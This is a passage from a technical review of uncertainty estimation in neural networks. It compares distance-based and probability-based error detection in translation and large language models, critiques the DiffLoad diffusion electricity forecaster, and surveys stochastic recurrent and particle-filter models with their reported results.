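Ren and colleagues interpret perplexity as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and distance as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This correspondence is only approximate, since an undertrained model may also spread its probabilities widely on familiar text. But each signal can detect errors that the other misses, for a geometric reason.

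The output layer divides the hidden space into regions, one for each word. A word's probability depends on how far the state lies from the boundaries between these regions, while the distance measure depends on how far the state lies from the training data. For example, an ambiguous use of "bank" can put the decoder state on the boundary between the regions for its two possible translations. Each translation then gets a probability of about 50%, even though many training states may lie nearby.

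An unfamiliar input may push the state deep into one region. With two candidate words, the softmax depends only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 2 gives the leading word a probability of 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives it 0.98. The model therefore becomes more confident as the state moves away from the boundary, even if the state has left the area that the training data cover. In that case, only the state's distance from the training data would show that the input is unfamiliar.

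An experiment with image classifiers fits this explanation. Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, compared softmax confidence with Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet photographs. Confidence was better at predicting mistakes on ordinary test images, with an AUROC of 0.844 against 0.786 for distance. Distance was slightly better at detecting images of objects outside the network's training classes, with 0.835 against 0.818. A small network that received both the confidence and information about the nearest training images scored higher than either on both tasks, with 0.862 and 0.846.

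Ramalho and Miranda suggest that ordinary mistakes happen mostly because the classifier confuses similar classes, even though the images are close to the training data. Better distance measures would not help with these mistakes.

### Filters that discard good translations

A good detector of unfamiliar inputs can make a system worse if the model handles those inputs well. Darrin and colleagues showed this by using detectors as filters for translation models. They set each threshold to reject about 20% of familiar inputs and measured the quality of the remaining translations with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

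| | Unfamiliar subject | Unfamiliar language |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU on familiar inputs, no filter | 46.9 | 60.5 |
| BLEU on unfamiliar inputs, no filter | 43.3 | 18.3 |
| BLEU on all inputs, no filter | 46.2 | 50.1 |
| BLEU on all inputs, distance filter | 45.4 | 55.3 |
| BLEU on all inputs, probability filter | 50.9 | 59.7 |
| Unfamiliar inputs removed by distance | 62.7% | 60.1% |
| Unfamiliar inputs removed by probability | 24.2% | 64.6% |

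When the language was unfamiliar, the translations were so poor that removing them was bound to raise overall quality. With an unfamiliar subject, such as medicine or law, the models did almost as well as usual. The distance filter removed 62.7% of these inputs, and overall quality fell slightly. Translations of the unfamiliar inputs that passed the filter had a BLEU score of 43.1, compared with 43.3 before filtering, so the filter discarded translations that were about as good as those it kept.

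The probability filter, which uses length-adjusted sequence probability, was worse than distance at detecting unfamiliar subjects, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.78. But it was the better filter, because it discarded far fewer inputs and raised BLEU by almost five points. Developers therefore need to measure how much worse their model does on unfamiliar inputs before using a distance score to reject them.

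### Training the distances to predict quality

Distance scores have been especially bad at detecting false answers from large language models. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks and three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The plain and relative Mahalanobis distances were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. The paper suggests that a made-up answer need not have unusual hidden states, because it comes from the same model as the correct answers.

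Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, found the same problem and changed the method in several ways. Their procedure needs a set of prompts, the model's responses and a quality rating for each response:

1. Split the examples into two parts. From the first part, keep only the responses whose quality passes a threshold.
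2. At every layer, fit a Gaussian to the token states of these good responses.
3. For each response in the second part, compute the Mahalanobis distance of every token at every layer and average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer.
4. Compress these numbers to ten, optionally add the sequence probability, and train a linear regression to predict the quality rating.
5. Refit the Gaussians on both parts, again using only good responses.

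The relative version also subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian at each layer.

Averaging the distances is different from measuring the distance of the average state $\bar h$. For a fixed Gaussian and a response of $T$ tokens,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{MD}(h_t) = \mathrm{MD}(\bar h) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_t-\bar h)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h_t-\bar h).$$

The second term measures how the tokens spread around their own average, which the older method does not measure. It can separate the two kinds of input in the earlier example, where the token states have identical averages. If the familiar states vary around (1, 1) and (−1, −1) with a variance of 0.1 in each direction, the fitted Gaussian has a variance of 2.1 along the line through these points and 0.1 across it. A familiar token at (1, 1) then scores $2/2.1 \approx 0.95$, while an unfamiliar one at (−1, 1) scores $2/0.1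 = 20$.

Fitting the Gaussian only to good responses makes the distance measure how far a response is from the model's successful answers, rather than from its training data. This raised the prediction rejection ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the question sets. With the regression added, the method is close to a probe, except that it receives one distance per layer instead of the whole hidden state.

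Vazhentsev and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion on eleven datasets. The older method, which averages the states first, had rejection ratios near or below zero on most of the datasets. On Llama, the regression with relative distances and sequence probability had the best average rank of 14 methods. However, it did worse than perplexity on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles when the quality measure was factual consistency with the article.

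They also tested a hybrid score, which combines sequence probability with the regression's output instead of using it as an input to the regression. The table shows rejection ratios for Llama when the training examples come from the same dataset as the test and when they come from all the other datasets.

| Test set | Sequence probability | Regression, same dataset | Regression, other datasets | Hybrid, same dataset | Hybrid, other datasets |
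|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum (chat summaries) | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.314 | 0.297 | 0.229 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.506 | 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 | 0.308 | 0.283 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 | 0.653 | 0.644 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 | 0.609 | 0.770 |

When the training data came from other datasets, the regression scored lower than sequence probability on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. Its score also depended on the quality measure. The table uses factual consistency for SamSum, but when Vazhentsev and colleagues measured word overlap with a reference summary instead, the regression scored only 0.207, against 0.452 for sequence probability. The hybrid was more robust and roughly matched or beat sequence probability on all five datasets, although the gain was negligible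 on three. Unexpectedly, it did better on MMLU with training data from other datasets, which suggests that the outcome also depends on details of the training.

The distances again worked best when combined with probability for finding false claims within longer answers. The regression on distances alone had an AUROC of 0.647. A probability score that accounts for whether alternative words would change the claim's meaning had 0.716, and the hybrid of the two had 0.750.

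Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, which tested the regression with plain distances and sequence probability on twelve sets of questions and factual statements. Its average AUROC was 0.712 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 0.746 for one with 8 billion. Sequence probability alone scored 0.660 and 0.653, so the distances added information. But a probe trained directly on the last token's hidden state did better, at 0.747 and 0.767, although Vazhentsev and colleagues had ranked the same kind of probe below their own method.

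Srey and colleagues conclude that the hidden states are more informative than the distances computed from them. This is plausible because a distance reduces thousands of numbers to one. But the two experiments are hard to compare. Srey and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.470 and 0.479 on MMLU, slightly worse than guessing, although the regression had its best result on MMLU in the original tests. Sequence probability was also no better than guessing in their MMLU test, so the prompts or the form of the answers probably differed as well.

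## How does a diffusion model turn a hidden state into a forecast interval?

DiffLoad, an electricity forecasting system by Wang and colleagues, samples its hidden states from a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce realistic data, such as images, by removing noise in small steps. It uses the resulting variation in its forecasts as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

### Adding noise and removing it

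DiffLoad's encoder is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, with two layers of 64 units. It processes the recent electricity load and produces a hidden state $h^0$. The system then adds Gaussian noise in $N$ steps:

$$h^{n+1} = \sqrt{\alpha_n}\,h^n + \sqrt{1-\alpha_n}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Each $\alpha_n$ lies between 0 and 1, so every step shrinks the state a little and adds a little noise. Sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, which means that all $N$ steps collapse into one:

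$$h^N = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_N}\,h^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_N}\,\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_N = \prod_{n=1}^{N}\alpha_n.$$

If $\bar\alpha_N$ is 0.64, for example, the noisy state consists of 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times random noise.

A second network, $\epsilon_\theta$, learns to undo this. It receives a noisy state and the step number, and estimates the noise that the state contains. Its training loss is the squared error of that estimate:

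$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\,h^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,\epsilon,\; n\big)\big\rVert^2.$$

This loss is a simplified form of an upper bound on the negative log probability of the hidden states, so minimising it teaches the network roughly how those states are distributed. To restore a state, the system starts from $h^N$ and repeats

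$$h^{n-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_n}}\left(h^n - \frac{1-\alpha_n}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}}\,\epsilon_\theta(h^n, n)\right) + \sqrt{\tilde\beta_n}\,z$$

until it reaches step 0. The bracket removes part of the estimated noise. The last term adds back a smaller amount of fresh noise $z$, with a variance $\tilde\beta_n$ that follows from the $\alpha$ values, except in the final step. Because of the random noise in both directions, the restored state $h^*$ is different every time.

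### A forecast with heavy tails

The decoder receives the restored state together with the load history. It outputs the location $\mu$ and scale $\sigma$ of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than a Gaussian:

$$f(y; \mu, \sigma) = \frac{1}{\pi}\,\frac{\sigma}{(y-\mu)^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Half of the probability lies within one $\sigma$ of $\mu$. The 95% interval is 12.7 times as wide as the 50% interval, compared with 2.9 times for a Gaussian.

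Wang and colleagues chose the Cauchy distribution because electricity records contain outliers and sudden jumps. With a scale of 1, a training example that the forecast misses by 1 unit pulls $\mu$ towards it equally strongly under a Gaussian or a Cauchy distribution. If the forecast misses by 10 units instead, the pull becomes ten times as strong under the Gaussian but falls to about a fifth of its strength under the Cauchy. A faulty meter reading therefore has little influence on the trained model.

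The encoder, the decoder and the noise-removing network train together on a joint loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} - \log\sigma + \log\big((y-\mu)^2+\sigma^2\big).$$

The last two terms are the negative log probability of the actual load $y$ under the Cauchy distribution, up to a constant. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in the experiments.

### From 100 runs to one interval

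To make a forecast, DiffLoad adds and removes noise 100 times for the same input, which gives 100 locations and 100 scales. The final location is the average of the locations. The final scale is a sum of two parts:

$$\bar\sigma = \underbrace{\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\sigma_i}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{q_u(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_{100}) - q_l(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_{100})}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Here $q_u$ and $q_l$ are an upper and a lower quantile of the 100 locations, so their difference measures the spread of the locations. The central interval that should contain the load with probability $p$ is then $\bar\mu \pm \bar\sigma\tan(\pi p/2)$.

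If the locations average 500 megawatts, the scales average 8 and the quantile difference is 2, the final scale is 10. The 50% interval then runs from 490 to 510 megawatts, the 75% interval from about 476 to 524, and the 90% interval from 437 to 563.

### Results on three electricity datasets

The study, published in *IEEE Transactions on Power Systems* in 2024, used three datasets. The first, GEF, comes from the Global Energy Forecasting competition. It contains the total load of a power system from 2012 to 2014 and is fairly stable. The second records a system's total load from March 2017 to November 2020, and its pattern changes abruptly with the COVID-19 pandemic. The third covers ten buildings with different uses, such as education, lodging and industry. Wang and colleagues kept the outliers in the building data to test the Cauchy output.

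They compared DiffLoad with five other methods based on the same GRU: the plain network, DeepAR (which outputs a Gaussian), Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian neural network and a deep ensemble. The table also includes a version of DiffLoad with a Gaussian output, and gives the mean absolute error of the point forecasts in each dataset's units.

| Method | GEF | COVID period | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
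| Plain GRU | 117.15 | 24,859 | 12.82 |
| DeepAR | 119.47 | 21,844 | 12.76 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 116.98 | 25,822 | 12.25 |
| Bayesian network | 116.29 | 20,806 | 12.74 |
| Deep ensemble | 115.30 | 21,044 | 12.48 |
| DiffLoad, Gaussian output | 115.37 | 22,512 | 12.38 |
| DiffLoad, Cauchy output | 110.44 | 20,308 | 11.18 |

DiffLoad with the Cauchy output had the lowest error on all three. Its lead was smaller on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is also better.

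| Dataset | Strongest rival | Rival's CRPS | DiffLoad's CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEF | Deep ensemble | 82.92 | 83.24 |
| COVID period | Bayesian network | 15,438.46 | 15,435.79 |
| Buildings | Deep ensemble | 9.21 | 8.72 |

The 0.02% difference on the COVID-period data is too small to count as an improvement. When *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) retrained one forecasting network with different random seeds, the CRPS had a standard deviation of up to 0.006 kilowatts, while average scores ranged from 0.438 to 1.462, so chance alone moved the scores by at least 0.4% in some cases. DiffLoad's slight deficit on GEF is also within that range. Only the 5% gain on the buildings looks substantial.

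CRPS equals the absolute error when a forecast is a single number, so comparing the two measures shows how much the uncertainty estimate contributes. On GEF, DiffLoad's absolute error was 4.2% lower than the ensemble's, but its CRPS was 0.4% higher. On the buildings, its absolute error was 10.4% lower than the ensemble's and its CRPS only 5.3% lower. Most of DiffLoad's advantage therefore comes from better point forecasts, and its distributions improve on its point forecasts less than the ensemble's do.

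The heavy tails may explain this. Wang and colleagues also report the Winkler score, which adds an interval's width to a penalty for outcomes that fall outside it. For 75% intervals, DiffLoad had the best (lowest) score on every dataset, with 121.03 against the ensemble's 124.64 on GEF, 23,399 against 23,886 on the COVID-period data and 13.60 against 14.36 on the buildings. It also had the best scores for 25% and 50% intervals. CRPS covers every interval, including those at 95% and 99%, where a Cauchy distribution is extremely wide. DiffLoad's central intervals on GEF may be good while its outer ones are too wide, which would matter to a grid operator who plans reserves for rare peaks.

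The weak result for dropout may not apply to other models. Dropout had the highest error on the COVID-period data, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between how dropout networks train and how they make predictions. But *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026), which tested a different architecture on five power grids, reports that dropout reduced CRPS by 13.7%, more than any of the model's other Bayesian components. Distributions over the weights of the feed-forward layers reduced it by 6.9%. DiffLoad tested dropout only at a rate of 25%, and another rate might have done better.

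### Diffusion or the Cauchy output?

DiffLoad uses a diffusion model and a non-Gaussian distribution, while the models it is compared with (the Bayesian network, the ensemble and the dropout model) all use Gaussian distributions. An ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, partly separates the effects of these two differences. The table gives the CRPS.

| Version | COVID period | Buildings |
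|---|---|---|
| No diffusion, Gaussian output | 16,263.42 | 9.35 |
| Diffusion, Gaussian output | 16,705.65 | 9.16 |
| Diffusion, Cauchy output | 15,435.79 | 8.72 |

On the COVID-period data, diffusion with a Gaussian output did 2.7% worse than the same model without diffusion, so the gain there depends on the Cauchy output. On the buildings, diffusion lowered the score by 0.19 and switching to the Cauchy output lowered it by another 0.44, so diffusion accounts for less than a third of the total improvement.

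The ablation lacks a fourth version, with a Cauchy output and no diffusion, so it is unclear whether diffusion helps once the output is robust to outliers. A model with only the Cauchy output might match DiffLoad, and it would need one run per forecast instead of 100. Or diffusion might help only when outliers no longer distort training.

Diffusion compares less favourably when all the methods use a Gaussian output. DiffLoad then roughly matched the ensemble on ordinary data, with far less training time. Its absolute error on GEF was almost identical to the ensemble's (115.37 against 115.30), and its CRPS on the buildings was slightly lower (9.16 against 9.21). But it did clearly worse than the Bayesian network on the COVID-period data, where the load pattern changed and its CRPS was 8% higher. This is a problem for a method meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, because such an estimate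 should be most useful during a sudden change.

### Is the spread really epistemic uncertainty?

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training data grow, and Wang and colleagues checked this on the COVID-period data. As they added training examples, DiffLoad's spread fell quickly at first and then slowly. The dropout model's spread kept fluctuating, and other methods sometimes became more uncertain with more data. Wang and colleagues attribute the slow later decline to the pandemic, because the model cannot learn what happens afterwards from additional pre-pandemic data.

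This is evidence for the epistemic reading, but it comes from one dataset and has another possible explanation. The decoder trains on noisy hidden states, so training pushes it to become insensitive to the noise. More data may simply strengthen this effect, which would shrink the spread even if the model's epistemic uncertainty about an unusual input had not fallen.

The amount of noise also affects the spread directly. Consider a hidden state that is a single number and follows a standard Gaussian across the training data. If the noise-removing network is perfect, the restored state follows

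$$h^* \mid h^0 \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\bar\alpha_N h^0,\; 1-\bar\alpha_N^2\big).$$

With $\bar\alpha_N = 0.9$, its standard deviation is 0.44, and with $\bar\alpha_N = 0.5$, it is 0.87. The choice of noise schedule therefore determines the spread. In this example, unlimited training data would not reduce the spread, and a state far from all training examples would have the same spread as a typical one. Real hidden states have more complicated distributions. A state between two clusters could end up in either after the noise is removed, so some unusual inputs may well produce a wider spread, but the method does not guarantee this.

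Too much noise could even remove the information about the input. Wang and colleagues took their $\alpha$ values from an earlier diffusion model for images. Over that model's full 1,000 steps, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_N}$ falls to about 0.006, so almost nothing of the original state is left. Fewer steps would preserve more of it. After all 1,000 steps, the noise-removing network would produce a hidden state typical of the training data in general, not of the current input, because it does not receive the load history. The decoder does receive the load history and could still make a good forecast, but the spread of its forecasts would mostly reflect how strongly it reacts to an irrelevant state.

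Evidence from language models also suggests that sampling settings matter. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on one billion hidden states of a Llama model. When they generated states in fewer than about 20 steps, the samples covered less of the real distribution. A user who took fewer steps to save time would therefore get a narrower spread, even though the forecasting model had not changed.

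DiffLoad converts the spread of the locations into a scale by taking the quantile difference that spans their central 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%, whichever gives the best CRPS on validation data. The widest candidate is about eight times as large as the narrowest if the locations follow a Gaussian distribution, and about twelve times as large if they follow a Cauchy. The same 100 runs can therefore yield very different amounts of "epistemic" uncertainty. Tuning on CRPS selects a suitable total width, but it does not show that the division into aleatoric and epistemic parts is right. If the aleatoric scale is too small, for instance, the tuning may compensate with a larger epistemic part.

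Adding the two parts is also questionable. The scales of independent Cauchy variables add up, which is one reason for choosing that distribution, but the 100 locations come from a neural network that receives roughly Gaussian noise, and they need not follow a Cauchy distribution. For independent Gaussians, the variances add up instead, so standard deviations of 3 and 4 combine to 5, not 7. The sum may also count some of the variation from the noisy hidden state twice, once in the quantile difference and once in the average scale, because the decoder learns a scale that covers all its errors, including those the noise causes.

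It would be simpler to keep the 100 Cauchy distributions and average them. This would directly approximate the integral over hidden states that defines sampling methods, without needing a quantile range or the addition rule. The result would still depend on the noise schedule.

The results tables do not report coverage, so they cannot be used to check whether the intervals are reliable. Wang and colleagues show plots in which the 75% interval is "sufficient to cover the actual load value", and they criticise other methods for slightly wider intervals. But a well-calibrated 75% interval should miss a quarter of the values, so an interval that covers nearly all of them is too wide. CRPS cannot replace a coverage test. In one comparison in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, two methods had similar CRPS (0.809 and 0.823), but their 90% intervals covered 83.2%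 and 73.9% of the outcomes.

### Where later forecasters put the noise

No independent replication of DiffLoad seems to have appeared, although its code is public. Most later diffusion forecasters follow TimeGrad and add noise to the quantity they predict instead of to the hidden state. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, identify TimeGrad as the first forecaster of this kind, and it also inspired DiffLoad. TimeGrad computes one hidden state from past data and leaves it unchanged. Its diffusion model then uses this state to turn random noise into a possible next value. *Probabilistic Limit Order Book Forecasting with Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the same design to financial markets.

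This difference affects both what the spread means and how training works. TimeGrad's samples vary because the same past can have different futures, which is aleatoric uncertainty. *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026), which uses TimeGrad's design for sales forecasts, notes that the noise-prediction loss also trains the recurrent encoder and describes this as important because the hidden state should suit noise removal. In that design, the encoder cannot change the sales figures that receive the noise.

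DiffLoad adds noise to hidden states that its encoder produces, so training could reduce the noise loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$, by making those states more alike. If every input had the same hidden state, the network could compute the noise exactly and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$ would be zero. This loss therefore encourages feature collapse, in which the encoder maps different inputs to nearly the same hidden state. The forecast loss discourages collapse, but perhaps only weakly, because the decoder also has direct access to the load history. Measuring how much the hidden states differ between inputs would show whether collapse occurs.

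Some forecasters also make an internal vector random but interpret it differently than DiffLoad does. *External Data-Enhanced Meta-Representation for Adaptive Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (2025) draws a random vector that depends on the recurrent hidden state and feeds it to the decoder. It learns the vector's distribution directly through variational inference instead of using diffusion. The vector represents hidden factors that influence future electricity demand, so its randomness reflects variation in the data rather than uncertainty about the model. A successor, *From Shared Demand Patterns to Local Uncertainty* (2026), keeps this interpretation. The climate model in *Monthly Diffusion v0.9* (2026) is closer to DiffLoad because it applies diffusion to compressed internal states. But it generates next month's state from a sample of the current one, so the spread of its forecasts describes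 how the climate may develop.

Researchers also disagree about which kinds of uncertainty a diffusion model captures when it is applied to the forecast itself. Huang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Net Load Forecasting for High-Penetration RES Grids*, present their model as quantifying both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Effective Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Fourier Adaptive Noise-Separated Diffusion* (2025) instead uses other networks to predict the regular parts of a series, so that the diffusion model only has to capture aleatoric uncertainty.

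Two further papers argue that an ordinary diffusion model does not isolate epistemic uncertainty. *Improved probabilistic regression using diffusion models* (2025) reasons that a single distribution can represent randomness in the data, but representing ignorance about that distribution usually requires a distribution over distributions. Its network therefore predicts a distribution for the noise at each step instead of a single estimate. By this standard, DiffLoad's epistemic term has no clear basis, because DiffLoad's noise-removing network gives only one estimate per step.

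In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026) estimate uncertainty in the model's weights using Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in those weights. They compute it for a random subset of the weights to reduce computation. On artificial time series, this filtered out implausible samples more reliably than other methods. Using only the last layer's weights was not enough. These results concern generated data, not load forecasts, but they suggest that randomness in a diffusion model's output is a poor substitute for an estimate of the uncertainty in its weights.

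*Non-stationary Diffusion For Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2025) criticizes earlier forecasters for ending the noising process at a Gaussian of the same width for every input. Its model first estimates how variable the outcome is for the current input, then adjusts the noise schedule accordingly. A similar change might help DiffLoad, but it would require first estimating how unfamiliar the input is, which is what DiffLoad's diffusion model is supposed to do.

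In language models, diffusion on hidden states has so far served purposes other than estimating uncertainty. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) applies it to internal states because small errors in removing noise from tokens can produce the wrong word. Luo and colleagues use a procedure much like DiffLoad's to repair hidden states after altering them to steer the model's behaviour. They mix the altered state with an equal share of noise, then remove the noise in 20 steps. When they did this to unaltered states of an 8-billion-parameter model, its prediction loss rose by only 0.05, so the restored states kept most of the information the model needed. Repeating the procedure for one input and comparing the outputs would give a language-model version of DiffLoad, but as with DiffLoad, it would be unclear what the spread of the outputs measures.

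## What other ways are there to sample hidden states?

DiffLoad makes its hidden states random by adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model. Several other networks learn random hidden states directly during training. Some newer methods instead create the randomness after training, by mixing the layers of a language model.

### Drawing the next state at random

Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration with Finite-State Probabilistic RNNs*, introduced ST-τ, a recurrent network with $k$ learned state vectors $s_1, \dots, s_k$. At each step, an LSTM computes an intermediate vector from the current input and the previous state. Comparing this vector with the learned states gives each state a preference $\theta_i$. The network then draws random weights from a Gumbel-softmax distribution:

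$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log\theta_i + \gamma_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp\big((\log\theta_j + \gamma_j)/\tau\big)}, \qquad \gamma_i = -\log(-\log u_i),$$

where each $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The next hidden state is the weighted average $\sum_i \alpha_i s_i$. Because the formula is smooth, training can adjust the temperature $\tau$ along with the network's weights.

Suppose two states have preferences of 0.7 and 0.3, and their random terms $\gamma$ are 0.2 and 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the second state gets a weight of 0.61. At a temperature of 0.1, it gets 0.99, so the network moves almost entirely to that state.

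A low temperature does not by itself make the network more deterministic, although Wang, Lawrence and Niepert argue that it does and that it therefore reduces the network's epistemic uncertainty. In the example, the second state gets the larger weight in 30% of draws at any temperature. Lowering the temperature only makes each draw more one-sided. Raising it pushes every draw towards equal weights, so the runs differ less. The network becomes deterministic only if the preferences themselves become one-sided.

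The paper separates the two kinds of uncertainty with the mutual-information formula, using paths through the states in place of weight settings, so variation between paths counts as epistemic. However, one of the paper's experiments shows that paths can also represent noise in the data. The training strings came from a random generator in which one step led to acceptance with probability 0.3, and the trained network reproduced this step with probability 0.29. More data would make that estimate more accurate but would not remove the randomness. Each state in this experiment stood for either acceptance or rejection, so the formula would count all of the randomness as epistemic.

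The calibration tests involved classifying heartbeat recordings into five classes and film reviews as positive or negative. The random models ran ten times per input, and the ensemble had ten LSTMs. The table gives error rates and expected calibration errors (ECE) in percent. "Scaled" means after temperature scaling, which divides the scores entering the final softmax by one number chosen on held-out data.

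| Method | Heartbeats: error | ECE | ECE, scaled | Reviews: error | ECE | ECE, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 1.40 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 10.42 | 3.64 | 1.19 |
| Ensemble | 1.51 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 10.56 | 3.45 | 1.26 |
| Bayesian network | 4.69 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 10.84 | 2.10 | 0.63 |
| Dropout | 1.51 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 10.56 | 3.41 | 2.34 |
| ST-τ, one state per class | 2.12 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 10.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

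Before scaling, ST-τ was the best calibrated on both tasks, but it made somewhat more errors. After scaling, it was the worst calibrated on heartbeats and second best on reviews. Its advantage on reviews also depended on the number of states. With ten states instead of two, its calibration error before scaling was 3.38%, about the same as dropout's. Learning the temperature during training is more useful where later scaling isn't possible, such as in reinforcement learning, where the network acts while it is still learning.

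ST-τ was also good at recognising unfamiliar text. With film reviews as the familiar text and product reviews as the unfamiliar text, its averaged class probability had an AUROC of 0.845, compared with 0.844 for the ensemble, 0.806 for dropout and 0.720 for the Bayesian network. The variance between its runs should reflect epistemic uncertainty more directly, but its AUROC was only 0.765 with the same ten states and 0.828 with 100.

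### Noisy attention and particle filters

Martin, Ollion and colleagues (2020), in *The Monte Carlo Transformer*, put the randomness into attention. The attention weights come from comparing a query vector at one position with key vectors at others, and the vectors being averaged are called values. This model adds Gaussian noise to the queries, keys and values, and to the average itself:

$$z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{\Delta}\pi_s(t)\,v_{t-s} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad x_t = G(z_t) + \eta_t.$$

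Here $\pi_s(t)$ are the attention weights over the past $\Delta$ steps, $v_{t-s}$ are the noisy values, and $G$ is a small network that turns the result into a forecast of $x_t$. The variances of all the noise terms are learned during training.

The noisy vectors are latent variables, meaning that the data do not show their values directly. A particle filter keeps track of plausible values with a set of "particles", each of which is one possible history of these vectors. For each new observation, it does the following:

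1. Weight each particle by how well it predicted the observation.
2. Draw a new set of particles at random in proportion to these weights, so that good ones multiply and poor ones tend to disappear.
3. Extend each survivor by one step with fresh noise.

For example, suppose three particles predict 1, 2 and 4, the observed value is 2, and the output noise has a variance of 1. The particles' weights are then about 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08. To forecast, the model combines their Gaussian predictions into a weighted mixture.

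Martin and colleagues first tested the model on artificial series in which each value was 0.8 times the previous one plus noise with a variance of 0.5. Its forecasts had a spread of 0.49 with ten particles and 0.52 with 30. The spread was at most 0.05 for the dropout models and 0.03 for a Bayesian LSTM, which the researchers considered a severe underestimate.

This comparison is not quite fair. The spread of the dropout and Bayesian runs represents uncertainty about the weights, which should be small when the model has learned the pattern well, and the test did not add output noise to those runs. The plain LSTM had a mean squared error of 0.50, so putting a Gaussian with that variance around its forecasts would also have matched the true noise. The experiment therefore shows that the Monte Carlo Transformer can learn how noisy the data are, but it does not show that the model can estimate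 the uncertainty that comes from what it has failed to learn.

The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals on five real series, with the average interval width in brackets. The dropout column uses whichever dropout model had the highest coverage.

| Series | Monte Carlo Transformer | Dropout | Bayesian LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 91% (1.85) | 84% (1.52) | 15% (0.23) |
| Air quality | 97% (3.17) | 77% (1.97) | 49% (0.72) |
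| Weather | 92% (2.90) | 75% (1.74) | 27% (0.38) |
| Energy use | 97% (1.33) | 96% (1.12) | 93% (1.08) |
| Share price | 98% (1.80) | 87% (1.42) | 34% (0.45) |

The Monte Carlo Transformer's coverage was much closer to 95% on four of the series, but its intervals were wider. On energy use, dropout achieved nearly the same coverage with narrower intervals. The Monte Carlo Transformer's point forecasts were not always as good. On the weather data, its squared error was 0.180, twice that of the better dropout LSTM.

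Repeated resampling also causes degeneracy, in which most particles end up sharing the same distant past. With 60 particles on the COVID-19 series, only two distinct histories remained for the first five of 60 steps. Martin and colleagues suggest limiting how far back resampling can reach. They tested only a Transformer with one layer and one attention unit, so it is unclear how well the method would work in a deep model.

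### Confining the noise to a last stage

Particle filters are easier to use on a small hidden state. Cohen, Charbit and Le Corff (2023), in *Last layer state space model for representation learning and uncertainty quantification*, therefore train an ordinary three-layer GRU first, freeze it, and replace its output stage with a small random one:

$$X_k = \tanh(AX_{k-1} + B\tilde U_k + c) + \eta_k, \qquad Y_k = \mathrm{sigm}(CX_k + d) + \epsilon_k.$$

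The GRU supplies the features $\tilde U_k$, six numbers per time step. $X_k$ is the random hidden state, $Y_k$ is the forecast quantity, and $\eta_k$ and $\epsilon_k$ are Gaussian noise. Fitting the matrices, offsets and noise variances uses a particle filter with 100 particles.

The test was to forecast the oil temperature in an electricity transformer for the next 24 hours, given the future power loads. The 95% intervals covered 98% of the outcomes, compared with 59% and 65% for two dropout models and 85% for a simpler linear state-space model. The root mean squared error was 0.24, about the same as for the better dropout model (0.25). Cohen and colleagues don't report interval widths. The dropout intervals again come only from the spread of the runs, so some of the gap in coverage may be due to missing output noise.

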